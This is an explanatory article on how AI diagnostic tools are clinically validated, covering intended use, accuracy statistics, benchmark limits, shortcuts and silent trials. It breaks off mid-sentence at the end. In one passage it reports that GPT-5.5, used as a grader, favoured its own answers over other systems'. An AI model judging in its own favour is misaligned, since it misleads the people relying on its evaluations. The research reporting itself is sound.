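# Clinical validation and ethical review of AI diagnostic tools before they are used on patients

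## What is an AI diagnostic tool, and what does it mean to validate one?

An AI diagnostic tool is software that uses machine learning to detect, rule out, rank or predict disease in an individual patient. In machine learning, a training program derives the rules for recognising a disease from large numbers of past cases, instead of a person writing them by hand. The input may be a scan, a microscope slide, a heart tracing, a health record or the patient's own account of the symptoms. Clinical validation tests whether the tool does what its maker intends in the patients it is meant for. Ethical review determines whether researchers may expose people to the tool, or use their data, for this testing.

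### Four kinds of tool

An image reader searches a scan for signs of disease. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared software that helps detect and locate lung nodules, pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) and other chest abnormalities. The software is reportedly one of the first cleared chest X-ray products derived from a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to narrower tasks.

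A risk predictor works from the health record. *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (2023) gives the example of a tool that identifies patients at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. (The International Telecommunication Union, or ITU, a United Nations agency, produced the report with the World Health Organization, WHO.) Such a tool predicts something that may not have happened yet, so the right answer is harder to establish than whether a film shows a nodule.

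Autonomous screening devices return a result that no clinician has to interpret. One example is LumineticsCore, first sold as IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018. Clinic staff photograph the retinas of a patient with diabetes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening later. AI was therefore already working alone on this one narrow task when ITU wrote in 2023 that AI working alone in a clinical setting appeared to be quite a way off.

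The newest kind is the language model that takes free text, such as a case description or a conversation, and returns a list of possible diagnoses. Google's research system AMIE also conducts the patient interview, by text chat. Regulators are still working out how to test such products. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to assess the risks of devices built on generative AI, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). PYMNTS's *FDA Weighs Clinician-Style Tests for Generative AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to make some of these devices demonstrate competence in their clinical tasks, much as clinicians must.

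### Intended use

A tool's intended use is its maker's written statement of what the tool does, which patients it is for, who uses it and at what point in care. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, looks for this statement in the maker's specifications, instructions and other product information, according to its *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017). ITU also wants the maker to describe the input data, the output, the tool's place in the patient's journey and its degree of autonomy.

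For the sepsis predictor, that means stating the age groups and whether the tool is for intensive care or other wards. A score that separates the sick from the well on an ordinary ward may fail to do so in intensive care, where nearly everyone has abnormal readings. Because each test covers one tool for one use, good results in adults don't show that the tool works in children.

A tool's intended use also determines how much of the product a study has to cover. DeepHealth's breast ultrasound tool detects lesions, characterises them and produces the report (Reuter, 2026, *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for AI tool that reads ultrasounds, creates reports*). A study of detection alone would leave the characterisation and the reports untested.

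The same software can carry different stakes depending on how its output is used. IMDRF sorts medical software into categories from I (lowest impact) to IV. Software for a critical condition, where a prompt and accurate diagnosis is vital to avoid death or lasting disability, falls into category II if its output only informs the clinician, III if the output guides the next test or treatment, and IV if the output is used to diagnose or treat directly.

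In *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) argue from this kind of difference that INTERNIST-1 needed no randomised trial, because it replaced a search of the literature. This early program used rules coded from a physician's knowledge to suggest possible diagnoses for a doctor to consider. The case is different for software that sorts radiology images into those that need further review and those that do not, because an error could keep a patient from care. The distinction seems right, but only as long as doctors treat the program's list as they would a literature search. IMDRF's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) warns that automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system over one's own knowledge, may develop over time and escape notice in early testing.

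If a maker's evidence falls short, its options include changing the software and changing the intended use to one that the evidence supports, a remedy IMDRF listed in 2017.

### Measuring accuracy

Measuring a diagnostic tool's accuracy requires a reference standard, which is the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the disease, such as a biopsy or a set of tests combined with months of follow-up. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) rules out any reference standard that takes the new test's result into account, since that would bias the comparison in the test's favour. For many tools that read medical images, the reference standard is expert opinion, and ITU considers it important to know how many experts there were, what training they had and how they settled disagreements.

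Sometimes a new test can only be compared with another imperfect test. The FDA then wants makers to report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. In the FDA's hypothetical example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 people, but both are wrong about 7 of those 211.

The same 220 people, set against a true reference standard, give this two-by-two table:

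| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 44 true positives (TP) | 1 false positive (FP) | 45 |
| **Not flagged** | 7 false negatives (FN) | 168 true negatives (TN) | 175 |
| **Total** | 51 | 169 | 220 |

All the usual measures come from those four numbers. Machine-learning papers often write "recall" for sensitivity and "precision" for positive predictive value.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Result |
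|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of ill patients flagged | TP / (TP + FN) | 44/51 = 86.3% |
| Specificity | Share of well patients left unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 168/169 = 99.4% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who are ill | TP / (TP + FP) | 44/45 = 97.8% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged patients who are well | TN / (TN + FN) | 168/175 = 96.0% |
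| Overall accuracy | Share of all patients classified correctly | (TP + TN) / total | 212/220 = 96.4% |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how the tool performs in people already known to have or not have the disease. The predictive values give the probability that a result is correct, which is what a doctor or patient wants to know once the result is in, and they change with how common the disease is among the people tested. Overall accuracy is the least useful figure in the table, because a program that flagged nobody would still be right about 169 of the 220 people (77%) while missing everyone who was ill.

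These figures are estimates from a sample. Only 51 people in the example were ill, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 74.3% to 93.2%. The tool might miss as many as about one ill patient in four, or as few as about one in fifteen. The interval for specificity, based on 169 well people, is 96.7% to 99.9%. Testing more patients would narrow both intervals but would not correct a bias, such as one caused by a faulty reference standard or a badly chosen group of patients.

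The table also requires a yes-or-no result. Many models produce a number instead, so someone has to choose the decision threshold above which it counts as positive. IMDRF's 2026 draft gives the example of a thermometer, which can report a temperature in degrees, a category such as "normal", or positive or negative for fever.

Suppose a tool gives three ill patients scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four well patients scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the threshold for flagging a patient is 0.5, the tool catches two of the three ill patients but also flags one of the four well ones. At 0.25, it catches all three ill patients but flags two well ones. At 0.8, it flags no well patients but misses two ill ones. Where to set the threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which is a clinical judgement rather than a statistical one.

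The AUC sums up performance across every possible threshold. The letters stand for "area under the curve", the curve being a plot of sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that the tool scores a random ill patient above a random well one:

$$\text{AUC} = P(\text{score}_{\text{ill}} > \text{score}_{\text{well}})$$

with ties counting as half. In the example there are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of one ill and one well patient, and the ill patient has the higher score in 9 of them, so the AUC is 0.75. Coin-tossing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Because the AUC covers all thresholds, it does not reveal how the tool performs at the one threshold a hospital will use. Khan and colleagues object further that it judges all patients at once and does not represent gains and losses for individuals.

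The AUC also does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the proportion of patients who turn out to be ill. If a tool is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 patients with a score of 0.3 turn out to be ill, or $P(\text{ill} \mid \text{score} = p) = p$. Halving all seven scores in the example would halve every predicted risk, but the AUC would still be 0.75 because the order of the patients would not change. Calibration can matter more than ranking for a risk predictor, because clinicians act on the number. IMDRF's 2026 draft lists poor calibration among the risks that arise when a tool's setting differs from the one in which its maker validated it.

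### The three questions of clinical evaluation

Regulators look for more than good accuracy figures. In 2017 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) divided clinical evaluation, the ongoing assessment of a tool's safety, effectiveness and performance, into three questions for every maker to answer.

Validation includes checking whether the tool's output is linked to the disease, which IMDRF calls valid clinical association. For a nodule on a chest X-ray, the maker can cite guidelines and published research. A new link takes more work to establish. IMDRF gives the example of software that combines mood or pollen count with gait and blood pressure to detect an early decline in health. A model may well find a pattern in such data, but the pattern may have no clinical significance.

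Analytical validation checks whether the software computes its output correctly. The maker shows that it meets its specification and turns input into output accurately and repeatably, often using curated databases or data from past patients. Repeatability is harder to show for language models, whose answers can vary with the wording of the prompt.

IMDRF uses "clinical validation" to mean establishing whether using a tool's output achieves the intended purpose, in the intended patients, in the course of care. It defines a clinically meaningful output by its positive effect on the health of a person or a population. But it also counts outcomes that relate to the software's own function, such as diagnosis, and its examples of suitable measures begin with sensitivity and specificity. A maker may rely on existing studies, even studies of a different intended use if it can justify the extrapolation.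 As written, this seems to let a maker clinically validate a tool that has never been used in a clinic.

IMDRF's publication of the three questions does not make them law anywhere. The FDA withdrew its version of the guidance on 7 January 2026, according to *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sheppard Mullin. But European Commission guidance on medical software still takes the concepts into account, and IMDRF's 2026 draft still cites the 2017 document. The draft distinguishes more firmly between external validation of a model, which tests whether its performance carries over to new data, and clinical evaluation, which covers the whole device, including the intended user and the workflow.

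### The four phases of the ITU and WHO group

The ITU and WHO group arranged the same territory as a sequence of four phases, with ethics and cost running through all of them.

In the purpose phase, the developer states the problem, the intended use and the expected benefits and harms, and argues that AI is a suitable solution. IMDRF's three questions do not include this step. Algorithmic validation then tests the model on stored data, first on held-back cases from the original source and then on independent data, with a comparison against current care. Clinical validation tests the whole tool in a clinical study with a relevant comparator and a meaningful endpoint. ITU treats the randomised trial as the ideal but accepts that a well-designed prospective observational study may be enough for some tools, particularly low-risk ones. Monitoring continues after deployment and includes audits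 of how errors occurred. The phases can overlap, for instance when a hospital considers a tool already in use elsewhere.

So "clinical validation" has two meanings. In IMDRF's scheme, a study of sensitivity and specificity on stored scans from the intended population can count as clinical validation. The ITU and WHO group calls the same study algorithmic validation and treats clinical validation as a later step, because good performance figures do not automatically improve patients' outcomes. Readers who see "clinically validated" in a product brochure therefore need to find out which kind of study was done.

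Health Education England, then the training body of the National Health Service, treated local validation as a further, separate stage. If a buyer doubts that the published evidence will hold for its own patients and equipment, it tests the tool on local data before relying on it.

### Who decides what

A regulator decides whether the maker may market the tool for its intended use. In the European Union, this decision often falls to a notified body, a private organisation that a member state designates to assess devices. An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, decides whether research on people or their data may go ahead. A data-protection authority supervises how makers, researchers and hospitals handle personal data, and can order them to stop unlawful processing. The hospital decides whether to buy the tool, which of its patients to use it on, and when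 to switch it off.

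## Why does a high benchmark score not show that a tool works in a clinic?

The evidence that reaches regulators and hospitals often begins with a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known answers that developers use to score their models. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. But a score measures performance only on the benchmark's cases. It carries over to a clinic only if the clinic's patients, records and users are similar enough, and they may differ in several ways.

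### Disease frequency

A benchmark in which half the patients are ill makes statistical sense, because a handful of ill people is too few to estimate sensitivity well. But it also makes a positive result look far more trustworthy than it will be in most clinics, where a smaller share of patients are ill.

Take a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and use it on two groups of 10,000 people:

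| | Half-ill benchmark | Population with 1% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill / well | 5,000 / 5,000 | 100 / 9,900 |
| True positives | 4,500 | 90 |
| False positives | 500 | 990 |
| Positive predictive value | 4,500/5,000 = 90% | 90/1,080 = 8.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 4,500/5,000 = 90% | 8,910/8,920 = 99.9% |

The tool is identical in both columns, yet in the second one, eleven of every twelve people it flags are well. With $p$ for the share of people who are ill, the general formula is

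$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - p)}$$

Negative results become more reliable as the disease gets rarer, so the same tool might still be useful for ruling the disease out.

Real clinics can be closer to the second column than a benchmark builder might guess. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.6% of patients at two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, had symptoms and a positive malaria test, although health workers had wanted to test 54% of patients. At that frequency, a positive result from the 90%/90% tool would be correct about one time in five.

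Some benchmarks include only sick patients. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built theirs from the records of 2,400 people who came to an emergency department with abdominal pain, all of whom had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). This benchmark can test whether a model tells the four diseases apart, but not how often it would wrongly diagnose one of them in someone with a harmless stomach ache.

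### Easy and hard cases

Accuracy also depends on the mix of diseases in the benchmark. OASST, one of the models Hager and colleagues tested, correctly diagnosed 82.0% of the patients with appendicitis but only 44.1% of those with pancreatitis. It would score about 74% on a benchmark with four appendicitis cases for every case of pancreatitis, and about 52% if the proportions were reversed. Appendicitis was easy to diagnose partly because radiologists explicitly described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or full of fluid in 83% of their reports on those patients.

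Newer models' scores also depend on which cases are used. *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5 mini scored 93.6% on a version of Hager's set that supplies all the information at the start, 66.0% on MedCaseReasoning and 26.7% on ER-Reason. A maker could truthfully publish only the first figure, but a buyer would learn little from it about how the tool would perform on their own patients.

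### Leakage

Leakage means that a model gets information in training or testing that it would not have in use. The simplest form is overlap, where the test cases were also in the training data, so the model can repeat an answer instead of working it out. Overlap is hard to rule out for language models because their training text may include published exam questions. Bean and colleagues had doctors write new cases for this reason.

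The case file can also give away the answer. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, an early test of ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, took 15 of its cases from hospital notes. The researchers processed the notes to hide the final diagnosis, but conceded that details in the discharge summaries might still make it obvious. A discharge summary is written when the patient leaves the hospital, so its writer usually knows the diagnosis.

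The remedy is to freeze each record as it stood at the moment of prediction, leaving out later notes, results not yet reported and discharge codes. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, but argue that it does not address a different problem.

### Shortcuts and the clinician's suspicion

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the right answer in the data but is not a sign of the disease. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed, with a portable scanner that leaves a mark on the film. A model could score well by learning to detect the mark, but it would then fail at a hospital whose scanner leaves none. Training does not prevent this, because it favors any pattern that reduces the average error.

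Models that use health records can rely on staff behaviour in the same way that imaging models can rely on the scanner mark. Yang and colleagues cite work on about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models used only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no laboratory results, vital signs or clinical notes. These models came close to the published performance of models that had the full record. Doctors and nurses do more for patients who worry them, and a model can detect that concern from the care they give.

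A model can score well on a benchmark by relying on signs that a doctor already suspects the disease. This matters most for a tool meant to detect a problem before anyone has noticed it. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a lactate test. A model that uses the order is relying on the doctor's suspicion, though this is not leakage, because the order is in the record when the model runs. External validation may miss the problem too, since doctors at other hospitals also order tests when they are worried.

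Counting predictions made after staff have begun planning treatment can greatly raise a tool's score. An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which had also done worse in outside tests than in its developer's, had an AUC of 0.62 across all the predictions it made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers left out predictions made after the first evidence that staff were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. An updated version's AUC fell much less, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90, when the evaluation stopped at the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, if one came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

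Yang and colleagues point out that neither drop measures exactly how much a model relied on clinicians, because cutting off the later predictions also changes the mix of patients and how many of them are ill. The two results still show that a developer has to run this test on each model. The developer should choose a sign of suspicion in advance, score only the predictions that come before it, and repeat the analysis with other plausible signs.

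A maker that says its tool recognises a change before clinicians do needs stronger evidence. In an example from Yang and colleagues, reviewers would judge whether a patient's recovery was already off course on the third day after pancreatic surgery, using only the information available by six that morning. They would review both patients who later had complications and patients who did not. The maker could then compare when the tool raised its alarm, when the problem became recognisable, and when staff responded.

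### Labels that stand in for the disease

The "known answer" in a benchmark is often a proxy that is easier to record than the disease itself. If developers use the first dose of antibiotics to mark the start of sepsis, their model learns to predict when doctors begin treatment. Official definitions can cause a similar problem. The consensus definition of a pancreatic fistula, a leak after surgery on the pancreas, refers to fixed days after the operation, so the recorded diagnosis may come days after the surgeon first becomes concerned. A model that predicts the recorded diagnosis two days ahead could still be warning of a leak the surgeon already suspects.

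Expert opinion is another proxy, and the Nigerian study tested it. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from the language model GPT-4 (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025, reproducibility package) and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without being told which was which.

The health workers reported after 95% of visits that the advice helped them provide better care. Academic physicians who only read the notes for 59 selected patients found errors in 63.4% of the original plans, and that share fell by 15.8 percentage points in the revised plans. Physicians who had examined the same patients saw a drop of only 3.6 points, which could have been due to chance. Across the 450 patients in the main comparison, the drop was 0.9 points. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and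 anaemia showed no significant increase in the number of cases detected.

The academics were not obviously wrong. Much of the disagreement seems to have concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the more highly trained reviewers may have had a better sense of the long-term risks. Or the treating physicians may have known which patients were unlikely to benefit from more aggressive treatment. In either case, the result would have been a clear success on a benchmark graded by the first group and almost nothing on one graded by the second.

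### A model alone and a model with a user

Bean and colleagues measured what happens when a member of the public has to describe the problem and act on the answer. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, on conditions ranging from the common cold to a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed which of five actions, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

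The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, each running a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in the fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
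| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people without a chatbot chose a course of action just as well as those with one, and their odds of naming a condition were 1.76 times as high.

In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out something important. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. The chatbots were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

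Neither exam questions nor simulated patients, the usual substitutes for testing on people, predicted these results. On exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its scores on each scenario were unrelated to those of the real participants.

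All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and the participants were only imagining their illness. The doctors had also removed any ambiguity about the right course of action, but real cases can be ambiguous. Newer models may ask better questions, though Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results for users. Adding a person does not always make results worse, though the example here involves users with medical training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 77.5% of diagnoses were correct among students with a language model, compared with 32.4% among those without.

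### Can a better benchmark close the gap?

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) argues that a high benchmark score only partly shows that a tool works in a clinic, because that conclusion also depends on assumptions. It divides these into two kinds. Task assumptions concern the conversation, for example that the benchmark's questions resemble what patients type. Outcome assumptions concern what happens afterwards, for example that the user will follow the model's answer or that a good rating from an expert means better health.

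The prompts $x$ and responses $y$ in a benchmark have a joint distribution $P_B$, and those in a clinic have a distribution $P_D$. Researchers can test a task assumption by collecting real conversations and checking whether $P_B = P_D$. An outcome assumption also depends on what patients do after the conversation, which neither distribution includes. If patients in two clinics had exactly the same conversations with a chatbot, but followed its advice in one clinic and ignored it in the other, their outcomes could differ, yet any benchmark made of conversations would give the chatbot the same score for both.

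Raman and colleagues then break down the gap between benchmark performance $R_B$ and performance in use $R_D$ into a contribution $\Gamma_a$ from each assumption $a$:

$$R_D - R_B = \sum_a \Gamma_a$$

Applied to the naming of conditions in Bean's study, the breakdown looks like this:

| What the researchers scored | Correct | Loss (points) | Kind of assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the doctors' full scenario | 95% | – | – |
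| Model's answer to one message in a user's words | 83% | 12 | Task |
| Model's answers over a whole conversation | 64% | 19 | Task |
| User's final answer | 34% | 30 | Outcome |

A benchmark with real patients' messages and full conversations could therefore have exposed about half of the gap. The other half appeared only when people made their own decisions. The formula is approximate because the size of each contribution depends on the order of the steps. Raman and colleagues do not expect the figures from this one study to hold everywhere.

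The central claim is partly true by definition, because Raman and colleagues call any study that records people's decisions a behavioural study, not a benchmark. But the definition reflects a real limit of benchmarks, which is that a fixed set of cases cannot contain people's reactions to a model built after the set was compiled. This limit matters less for some tools, such as autonomous retinal screening devices, although patients still have to attend their referral appointments.

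Of the four studies they cite for a gap between evaluation and use, only Bean's and Abaluck's observed people using a model. Hager's compared exam results with results on stored hospital records, which are themselves a benchmark. The fourth, by Tiller and colleagues, put 250 questions to five chatbots in February 2025 and judged half of the answers problematic, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. Nobody acted on those answers, and the researchers had designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, which they acknowledge may have overstated the problem. The study seems to show how the choice of questions affects a score more than it shows a gap between evaluation and use.

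Raman and colleagues answer the objection that benchmarks have worked well in the rest of machine learning by arguing that a coding test resembles real coding, whereas care depends on how patients behave. They propose testing in stages, starting with a benchmark, then a sample of real conversations, and then behavioural studies or randomised trials of the most important assumptions about outcomes.

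### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are cheap and put no patient at risk. For *MIMIC-Note-Extract*, Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues (2026) spent about €1,900 turning 300,720 discharge summaries into structured tables, then used the tables to build a benchmark of 10,000 cases and 19 diseases. By contrast, the Nigerian study took four months and required a physician to see every patient again.

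A poor benchmark score can also be enough to reject a tool without a clinical trial. For example, Hager and colleagues gave their models laboratory results with the normal range and asked whether each was below, within or above it. Llama 2 Chat recognised only 26.5% of the low results.

Rejecting a tool because of a low test score can also be unfair. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 written cases to test OpenAI's consumer health product, which advises people on how urgently to seek care. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the product underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 64.8% of the cases that people could manage at home. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes part of the measured failure to the exam-style format, which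 differs from the way patients write.

The best scores have risen a lot since Hager's study. In 2024, Llama 2 Chat diagnosed 58.8% of cases correctly when given all the information, and 45.5% when it had to request examinations and tests itself. GPT-5 mini's 93.6% was on the first, easier task. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) cites a study in which a language model outperformed physicians on tasks that included second opinions on 76 emergency room cases.

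Models have improved less consistently on other tasks. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* and found no overall improvement in the newer ones; the best reached 74% accuracy. In *MentalHospital* (2026), which used simulated psychiatric interviews, medical trainees scored an average of 27 points higher than the strongest specialised medical model on measures of clinical competence.

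Models achieve high scores on hospital records with help from clinicians, who may already have done much of the diagnostic work. The records contain results only for the tests that clinicians chose to order, and the model starts from a history that a clinician has already taken and written up. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) objects to this starting point, citing a classic study in which the referral letter and history alone led to the finally accepted diagnosis in 66 of 80 new outpatients.

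Benchmarks built from real clinical queries are closer to clinical use. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical search tool. They asked 149 physicians to compare pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 24.7 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Claude Opus 4.8 (−1.5) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (−2.1) won about as often as they lost. GPT-5.5 (−21.1) did worst, perhaps partly because its answers were usually shorter and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

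These are preferences between answers, so they don't measure how often any system is wrong. OpenEvidence also ran the survey, and only 149 of the 12,000 physicians it emailed completed the evaluation. Replacing the physicians with language models would be cheaper but doesn't yet look safe. The models mostly agreed with the physicians on which system was best, but GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its overall rankings correlated negatively with the physicians'.

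Another study, which took its questions from an organisation's ChatGPT system, found that general-purpose models beat specialised tools, including OpenEvidence. In both studies, the kind of tool whose users had supplied the questions did better. The results may conflict because doctors bring different questions to different products, but the second study's different scoring method and its use of 12 graders from one institution could also explain the difference.

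## How is a tool tested before it affects anyone's care?

Researchers can test a tool on real patients without changing their care, as long as its output doesn't reach the people treating them. Most of these tests are diagnostic accuracy studies, which compare the tool's output with a reference standard.

### What makes an accuracy study sound

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a tool finds lung nodules on its chest X-rays. The researchers first write a protocol that sets out the intended use, the patients, the reference standard and the planned analysis. Without one, they could try several definitions of a nodule after seeing the results and publish the most flattering. They also freeze the software, recording its exact version and installing no updates until the study ends, so that all the results come from the same version.

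The study should include consecutive patients, meaning everyone who meets the entry criteria over a set period. A researcher who picks 100 obvious tumours and 100 healthy volunteers leaves out the unclear images that doctors most want help with, which tends to make the tool's measured sensitivity and specificity too high.

Every patient should get the same reference standard, whatever the tool's output. For example, suppose a tool flags 80 of 100 patients who have nodules. If only flagged patients get a CT scan, and doctors find nodules in 5 of the other 20 patients by other means, the study will count 80 out of 85 and report a sensitivity of 94% instead of 80%. The experts who read the CT scans should also not see the tool's output.

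Researchers also need to fix the decision threshold in advance. If they pick whichever threshold works best in the study's data, its success will be partly luck. A threshold that suits one hospital may not suit another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model at four health systems. The model predicts sepsis risk and comes with the US company Epic's health record software. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed a threshold of 14 on the model's scale of 0 to 100, and another needed 37. A hospital that sets its own threshold should therefore choose it on one group of patients and test it on another.

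The protocol also has to specify what happens when the tool can't give a usable answer, for example because a film is blurred. Leaving such patients out can hide a large weakness. Epic advises against relying on its model's scores in the first hour of care until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. The 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining patients, and it drops to about 42% if the excluded patients count as missed.

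Finally, the researchers list the subgroups they will examine, such as age groups, ethnic groups or types of scanner. With enough subgroups, the tool will seem to perform unusually well or badly in one of them by chance, so a finding in a subgroup they didn't list is only a reason to look again in new patients.

### How many patients a study needs

Only ill patients count towards sensitivity, so their number determines how precise the estimate is. To estimate an expected sensitivity $p$ to within a margin $d$ on either side, with 95% confidence, a study needs roughly

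$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

ill patients. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 points, that is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.05^2} = 138.3$$

or 139 ill patients. If 1% of patients have the disease, the researchers will need about 13,900 consecutive patients to find them. That figure is an average, so they should plan for more or keep going until they have 139. The same study would measure specificity to within about half a point, because nearly 13,800 of its patients would be well.

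Halving the margin of error from 5 points to 2.5 quadruples the number of ill patients needed, from 139 to 554. A study may also need more than 139 to show that a tool meets a minimum standard. If the protocol requires the lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity to be at least 85%, a tool whose true sensitivity is 90% will fail about half the time in a study with 139 ill patients.

Each subgroup needs its own 139 ill patients for the same precision. If a group makes up a tenth of patients and has the disease as often as everyone else, the study would have to enrol about 139,000 people. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues analysed 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine in Boston in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), but only 54 of the sepsis cases were in patients under 34. The Epic model's sensitivity was 35.2% in that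 group, against 62.0% overall. The margin of error for the younger group is about 13 percentage points either way, so the model probably misses more of their cases, but 54 cases are too few to show how many more.

Narrower entry criteria reduce the number of patients needed to test a tool. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (2025) describes a sepsis tool that its developers tested on 754 emergency visits, of which 139 (18.4%) involved sepsis. That sample was large enough because sepsis was so common among the patients who met the criteria. A hospital that ran the tool on everyone, with sepsis in perhaps 3% of visits, could not expect the same predictive values.

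### Tests on stored records

In a retrospective external validation, researchers run the finished tool on past records from hospitals that played no part in building it. This is the cheapest way to test the tool on data from 13,900 patients, and it can quickly show that the tool depends on one hospital's scanners or practices.

When a tool is tested on stored records, the reference standard has to be whatever the hospital recorded, and patients who never had the relevant diagnostic test are missing. Stored data can also be tidier than live data. For example, a laboratory result may carry the time when a nurse drew the blood instead of the time when the result arrived, so the tool gets it earlier than it would on a ward. If the hospital was already using the tool, its alerts may have changed the care that the records describe.

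### Reader studies

A reader study tests whether clinicians do better with the tool than without it. The same clinicians read the same cases both ways, usually several weeks apart so that they forget the details. Half of the clinicians start with the tool in case the order matters. ITU treats reader studies as part of algorithmic validation, the stage before a clinical study.

If ten radiologists each read 200 films, the study has 2,000 readings for each condition, but they are not independent. All ten radiologists can misread the same difficult film, and a careless radiologist can misread many films. The analysis has to allow for both, or the confidence intervals will be too narrow.

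Reader studies usually include a much higher proportion of cases with disease than a clinic does, which can make a bad trade-off look like a good one. Suppose half of the 200 films show a nodule, and the tool raises the average radiologist's sensitivity from 80% to 86% but also raises the false alarm rate from 10% to 13%. On average, each radiologist finds six more nodules but raises three more false alarms. Among 10,000 people of whom 1% have nodules, the same change would lead to six more nodules found but 297 more false alarms.

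The radiologists also know that no patient depends on their answers. They may take more time than they would in a busy clinic, or check the tool's suggestions more carefully than they would after a year of using it.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the tool runs on live data, with their gaps and delays. Nobody giving care sees the output, so it can't influence the treatment or the reference standard. The researchers then wait to find out who falls ill.

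*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The hospital group was considering version 2 of the Epic model and had trained it on about 250,000 of its own patient visits and stays from 2023. Between March and August 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes. The researchers had calculated a minimum sample size and left the model unchanged throughout. An ethics committee approved the trial and waived consent because the risk was minimal.

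The final analysis covered 198,494 encounters and used three established definitions of sepsis:

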